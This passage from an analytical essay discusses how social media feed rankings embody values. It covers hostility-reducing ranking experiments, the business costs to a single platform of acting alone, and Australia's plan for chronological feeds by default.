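Piccardi and colleagues' low-hostility feed is a very clear case of embodied value in van de Poel and Kroes's sense. The researchers built the ranking to test whether less exposure to hostile posts would reduce hostility, and they used random assignment to show that the ranking caused the reduction. X's boost for replies to friends may have been just as deliberate, but X published no data on whether it worked.

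The researchers used the same scoring system to make other participants more hostile, so the system doesn't by itself favour peace between the parties. Which value it promotes depends on whether a designer uses the score to push posts down or up.

One ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge added news to improve people's knowledge of current events. It did not measurably do so, but it was one of the two rankings most effective at reducing hostility. By van de Poel and Kroes's definition, it embodies neither value, because it fails to improve knowledge and nobody designed it to reduce hostility.

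Choosing which values to encode is harder than encoding them. Piccardi and colleagues' scale adds a point for opposing cooperation between the parties, so a nineteenth-century campaigner who refused any compromise over slavery would have received one. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, expert judges helped select three of the rankings from a competition, and the researchers chose the other two. Google's Jigsaw unit, which had made the classifiers, provided some of the funding. That may be a sensible way to run an experiment, but few people would want to set the rules for a whole country's feeds that way.

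Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive should have this power instead. They also point out that values conflict. For example, engagement ranking can help members of a marginalised group find each other and organise, but also help people who want to harass them.

### What one firm can afford

A company that has chosen a value still has to consider how it will affect the business. Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports no statistically significant effect on engagement and suggests that any effect would be small. That would not reassure a cautious manager, because the repost rate was 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but a real drop of more than a third would matter to a company.

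The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives a better idea of what platforms might lose, because it was larger and longer. Its rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased active use of X by 0.32 minutes. Stray, Baker and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has to give up business to do more good. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly with two of the five rankings.

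A firm may not be able to tell from these figures what it would lose by acting alone, because the extension changed all three sites at once. Suppose two platforms each earn 100. If only one demotes hostile posts, some of its users move to the other, and the platforms earn 95 and 105. If both demote them, people spend slightly less time online and each platform earns 99. Both managers might think the second outcome well worth the loss of 1, but neither can bring it about alone, and each platform earns more by not demoting the posts, whatever the other does. Under a rule that applied to both, a platform that demotes hostile posts would lose 1 instead of 5.

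A hostile feed is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, at least when rivals would take the users a firm lost. Breaking up a dominant platform might help users whose interests conflict with the firm's, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because new competitors would still compete for users and the people who bear the costs may not be users. Bursztyn and colleagues argue similarly in their policy brief, favouring restrictions on features that worsen the fear of missing out, even in competitive markets.

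### Newest posts first

A chronological default is a rule that could apply to every platform. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that the Australian government was moving ahead in September 2026 with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, so that users would see a chronological feed unless they asked for something else.

The main argument for the plan is that sorting by time gives a post no advantage for provoking people. In the Bluesky experiment, William Brady of Northwestern and his colleagues built three feeds and assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to them around the 2024 election. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Bluesky's users lean left, so the figures may differ on other platforms.

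A default also leaves people free to choose the algorithm. Many won't bother, as Meta found when it let users hide like counts, so the policy is more powerful than it sounds.

Meta and other platforms reply that people say they want a feed without an algorithm but use the service less when they get one. Hutchinson asks whether less use would be bad. The student experiment gives him some support, because trapped users may be glad if everyone uses the app less at the same time. But this is an argument for less use, and chronological order is only one way to achieve that.

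Chronological order is also a choice about whose posts people see. An account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as much space as a friend who posts once, and creators who notice this will post more often. The chronological feeds in Guess and colleagues' experiment contained more content from untrustworthy sources. A purely chronological feed would show the town's misleading video to everyone who followed its maker, however much harm it did.

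Brady's third feed reduced the prominence of very frequent posters and toxic posts, and made constructive conversation more likely to appear. People who used it saw less outrage than people on the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. A government could require a feed like this instead of a chronological one, but it would have to define "toxic" and "constructive", whereas anyone can check whether posts are in chronological order.

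Australia's government would become one of the designers of every feed the rule covered by choosing the default. If it chose chronological order to give people more control over what they see, and the rule worked, those feeds would embody user control by van de Poel and Kroes's definition, even at companies that had opposed the rule.
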